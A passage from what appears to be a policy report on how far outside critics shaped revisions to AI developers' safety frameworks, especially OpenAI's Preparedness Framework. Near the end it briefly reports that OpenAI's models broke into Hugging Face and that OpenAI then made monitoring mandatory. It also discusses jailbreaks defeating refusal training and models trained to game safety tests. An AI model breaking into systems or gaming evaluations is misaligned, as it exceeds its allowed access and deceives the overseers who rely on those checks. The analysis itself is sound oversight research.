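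That may be enough to test a particular safeguard, but it is less suited to finding problems that OpenAI hasn't thought to ask about, which is why Von Arx considers interviews important. An employee who wants to raise such a problem privately may not be able to if the assessor has to tell OpenAI first. The Associated Press reported that in October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said the dismissals were for a breach of trust over sensitive information and were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The three disputed that account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR.

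## What developers' change logs and statements credit for their changes

METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and then Anthropic's planned corrections to it, so readers can match the corrections to METR's objections. Critics who work only from public documents rarely get such a clear record of their influence. Any influence they have should appear in developers' change logs or in the notes developers add when they correct a system card.

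### Whom the developers name

Anthropic lists eight updates in the changelog of its July 2026 policy, and OpenAI lists twelve changes in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. Neither company names an outside critic in any of these twenty entries.

The closest thing to a credit is on Anthropic's web page of policy updates, where the company mentions the unnamed readers behind the two clarifications in version 3.1, published 37 days after version 3.0. The more important edit was to the threshold for automated research, and in the policy's changelog Anthropic attributes it to "further discussion" without mentioning readers. Anthropic also says on the web page that neither edit significantly changed the substance, but in the changelog it says that the threshold edit involved "some substantive changes".

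Developers also give outside critics little credit when they correct system cards. Google added a mention of outside testers to the Gemini 2.5 Pro card twelve days after publishing it, but did not credit the people who had asked about testing. xAI removed a tester's name from the Grok 4 card without noting the change.

A company may act on a criticism and keep quiet about where it came from, so it also helps to check whether the disputed wording changed. In the best-documented disputes, critics objected to eight particular passages:

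- Developers rewrote two of them roughly as critics wanted: Anthropic's ambiguous research threshold and OpenAI's original method of testing safeguards.
- They loosened or deleted two others, which were Google's trigger for a new risk assessment and xAI's honesty limit.
- Anthropic left three alone until it replaced the whole policy: the word "routinely", the abandoned promise to define ASL-4 early, and the exception for insiders.
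- OpenAI promised to reword its rule on misalignment safeguards but had not published a new version by mid-August 2026.

These disputes attracted unusual attention, so the proportion may not hold for criticism in general.

### OpenAI's original test for safeguards

In its first Preparedness Framework, a beta version from December 2023, OpenAI planned to score each model before and after adding safeguards. If a model still scored High after safeguards, OpenAI would not deploy it until the score fell to Medium.

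In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman criticized scoring a model's risk after training it to refuse. He called the approach "totally inadequate" because safeguards that work against direct questions may fail when someone tries to defeat them. Suppose a model can help a novice make a weapon, and OpenAI trains it to refuse. When testers repeat their questions, the model refuses and its score falls to Medium, but a user with a working jailbreak can still get the same help as before.

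OpenAI dropped the second score in April 2025, calling its earlier approach "flawed" in the change log. Under version 2, it identifies the ways a harm could happen, chooses safeguards for each, and decides how to measure whether each safeguard works well enough. For example, OpenAI might test whether a model resists jailbreaks by having experts attack it and recording how much effort a successful attack takes.

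This correction was important because OpenAI began to rely on safeguards three months later, with ChatGPT agent. Under the old rule, OpenAI could have cleared such a model by showing that the model refused plain questions.

However, Stein-Perlman explained the flaw only after OpenAI had fixed it. In *OpenAI preparedness framework*, his review of the beta dated 18 December 2023, he summarised the two-score rule without objecting to it (Stein-Perlman, 2023). He complained that the thresholds seemed too high and that the deployment rules seemed to cover only external releases. He thought OpenAI's focus on misuse was reasonable for now, but that it would eventually need to say more about what evidence would show a model was aligned.

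SaferAI came closer to criticising the rule in *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, which it sent to OpenAI as feedback. It asked how OpenAI would lower a dangerous model's rating. SaferAI warned that developers who made only the changes needed to pass a test would favour training methods that are good at gaming the test. They might also produce a model just below the threshold in every category, which could be more dangerous than a model over a single threshold. SaferAI was worried about training rather than jailbreaks, but its argument also implies that a lower second score proves little.

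In March 2025, a month before the rewrite, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argued that companies should report what a model can do without safeguards, because attackers can use jailbreaks to get around them. But it also recommended reporting the results with safeguards in place. OpenAI could have taken the idea for its correction from this paper, from SaferAI or from its own staff, and it hasn't said which.

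### What became of the other requests

The beta attracted many other suggestions. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz welcomed the document but found it very vague in places and thought the Critical thresholds were too high. The forum post *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* praised the beta and recommended that OpenAI specify its safeguards for high-risk models and hold emergency drills more often. The table compares the main requests with version 2.

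| Request about the 2023 version | Who made it | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Specify safeguards for High models | SaferAI and the forum post | Adopted, with different safeguards for each danger |
| Say more, eventually, about how to show that a model is aligned | Stein-Perlman | Partly adopted: five possible arguments for safety, but no required level of confidence |
| Cover models used inside the company | Stein-Perlman | Partly adopted: misalignment safeguards clearly triggered only by cyber ability |
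| Lower the thresholds | Stein-Perlman, Mowshowitz and SaferAI | Mixed |
| State the likelihood as well as the severity of harm | SaferAI | Not adopted |
| Put outsiders on the Safety Advisory Group | SaferAI | Not adopted |
| Leave a safety margin below each threshold | Stein-Perlman | Not adopted |
| Commit more firmly to outside checks | Stein-Perlman | Reversed: outside evaluation only if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it |
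| Hold more emergency drills | The forum post | Reversed: OpenAI gave drills a lower priority, in favour of continuous testing |

OpenAI fully adopted only one of the nine requests. The two it partly adopted are somewhat better evidence of influence than the correction to the safeguard test, because Stein-Perlman had made both in public 16 months earlier. But he also noted in the same review that Anthropic's policy already covered internal use, so OpenAI could have got that idea from Anthropic.

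OpenAI raised some thresholds and lowered others. In 2023, one way for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity was to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". In 2025 OpenAI changed this to "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is much easier to meet.

OpenAI raised its Critical threshold for AI research. Previously, a model was Critical if it could do such research fully autonomously, for example by finding a way to double computing efficiency. The new definition requires either a superhuman research agent or progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months. Mowshowitz objected to the second measure in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He argued that at that speed a new generation of models would arrive about every four weeks, so at least three would have appeared before OpenAI could confirm that the threshold had been crossed. He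 had learned that the measure was only a secondary backstop, but still thought it would come far too late.

### Credit to competitors

In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI thanked "external researchers and industry peers" without naming any. In the framework's footnotes, however, it wrote that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track.

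Under OpenAI's five criteria, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Mowshowitz traces the last criterion to Meta and had publicly attacked it when Meta proposed it. He suspects that it explains why OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, since OpenAI seems to regard the harm from persuasive models as reversible. He objects that people might not want to reverse the harm once a model has persuaded them.

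Developers' acknowledgements probably understate how much critics contributed, because it is easier for a company to credit a competitor than a critic. Citing a competitor's similar policy suggests that the industry is converging on good practice, while thanking a critic may mean admitting a mistake.

Critics also disagree with each other. When they want opposite things, almost any edit will match somebody's advice, so a match is weak evidence that the advice caused the edit. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI was right to drop persuasion. He also welcomed the removal of "unknown unknowns", a category for dangers nobody had yet identified, because he thought it had never made sense and OpenAI had ignored it. SaferAI had praised OpenAI for including that category, and Mowshowitz regretted its loss. Overall, Stein-Perlman found version 2 "clearly better" than the original, though still inadequate,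 while Mowshowitz considered it a step backwards.

### Changes missing from the logs

Mowshowitz rightly warned readers not to rely on OpenAI's change log because it was incomplete. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test its models at least every time effective training compute doubled, which SaferAI had singled out for praise, and to have independent third parties audit the results. OpenAI dropped both promises in version 2 without listing either deletion in the log.

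The log also gives little idea of what some changes do. OpenAI describes one as clarifying its "focus on marginal risk", but the new section allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously, announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Stein-Perlman thought these were good conditions, but he did not trust OpenAI to meet the last one.

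Some developers have explained even less. In a revised edition of their study of twelve frameworks, Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards unless it publishes a change log and its reasons. Google DeepMind, for example, removed a list of the evidence it would use to monitor models after release. It also began to consider how much risk a release would add compared with competitors' models. xAI changed its promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency to say that it "may notify" them. The companies may have had sensible reasons for these edits, but they didn't explain them.

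Stelling and colleagues contrast these cases with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which dropped the promise to pause but came with a long public explanation. Giving such an explanation is clearly better practice. Readers also need an easy way to see exactly what changed, but by May 2026 Anthropic's web page offered marked-up comparisons only for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. The missing comparisons include those for the versions that dropped the promise to define ASL-4 early and the promise to pause. A comparison for version 3.0 might have been unreadable because the policy was completely rewritten, but that doesn't explain the omission for version 2.1, which Anthropic described as a minor update.

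### Incidents, laws and stronger models

OpenAI gave four reasons for its 2025 rewrite: stronger models would soon need reliable safeguards, more frequent releases required faster testing, more companies were building frontier models, and the field had gained experience. It mentioned outside publications only under the last reason. Anthropic attributed version 3.0 of its policy to what it had learned from using the policy for more than two years.

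OpenAI's actions in 2026 allow a rough comparison of how it responded to criticism and to an incident. In February the Midas Project complained about missing misalignment safeguards, and six months later OpenAI still hadn't published its promised clarification. In July its models broke into Hugging Face. By 18 August, according to Constantin, OpenAI had made its new monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and was rewriting the framework. OpenAI cited the break-in and early evidence that Astra might be Critical as the two developments that underscored the growing risks.

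OpenAI clearly responded faster to the break-in and Astra than it had to the complaint. The break-in and Astra came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. The complaint may have helped indirectly by giving OpenAI a public account of the weakness before it needed to fix it.

Legal deadlines explain the timing of other revisions, but not which promises companies included or removed. xAI, for example, reissued its framework two days before SB 53 took effect. The law didn't require xAI to delete its honesty limit, although it gave the company a reason to avoid promises that a prosecutor could enforce.

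Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. SaferAI's own experience offers little support for this so far. It published ratings in October 2024, but the two companies that revised their frameworks during its next round of scoring both lost points. Ratings may take longer to work, or may prevent companies from weakening their policies even further, but these scores wouldn't show either effect.

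### The New York and Illinois laws

Critics may have had more influence on legislators than on companies. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

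In July 2026, Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

Both laws contain measures that critics had asked for. Kasirzadeh suggested building safety frameworks into regulation in 2024, and Stein-Perlman had wanted firmer commitments to outside checks since 2023. But legislators could have got the same ideas from the companies. Williams and Freund describe the developers' frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Independent audits also had a precedent in the promise that OpenAI made in 2023 and dropped in 2025.

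OpenAI had also supported bills in both states, so legislators were encouraged by at least one large developer as well as by critics. A sponsor's statement or committee report that cited a particular critique would be much better evidence of influence than the similarity between what critics wanted and what the laws require.
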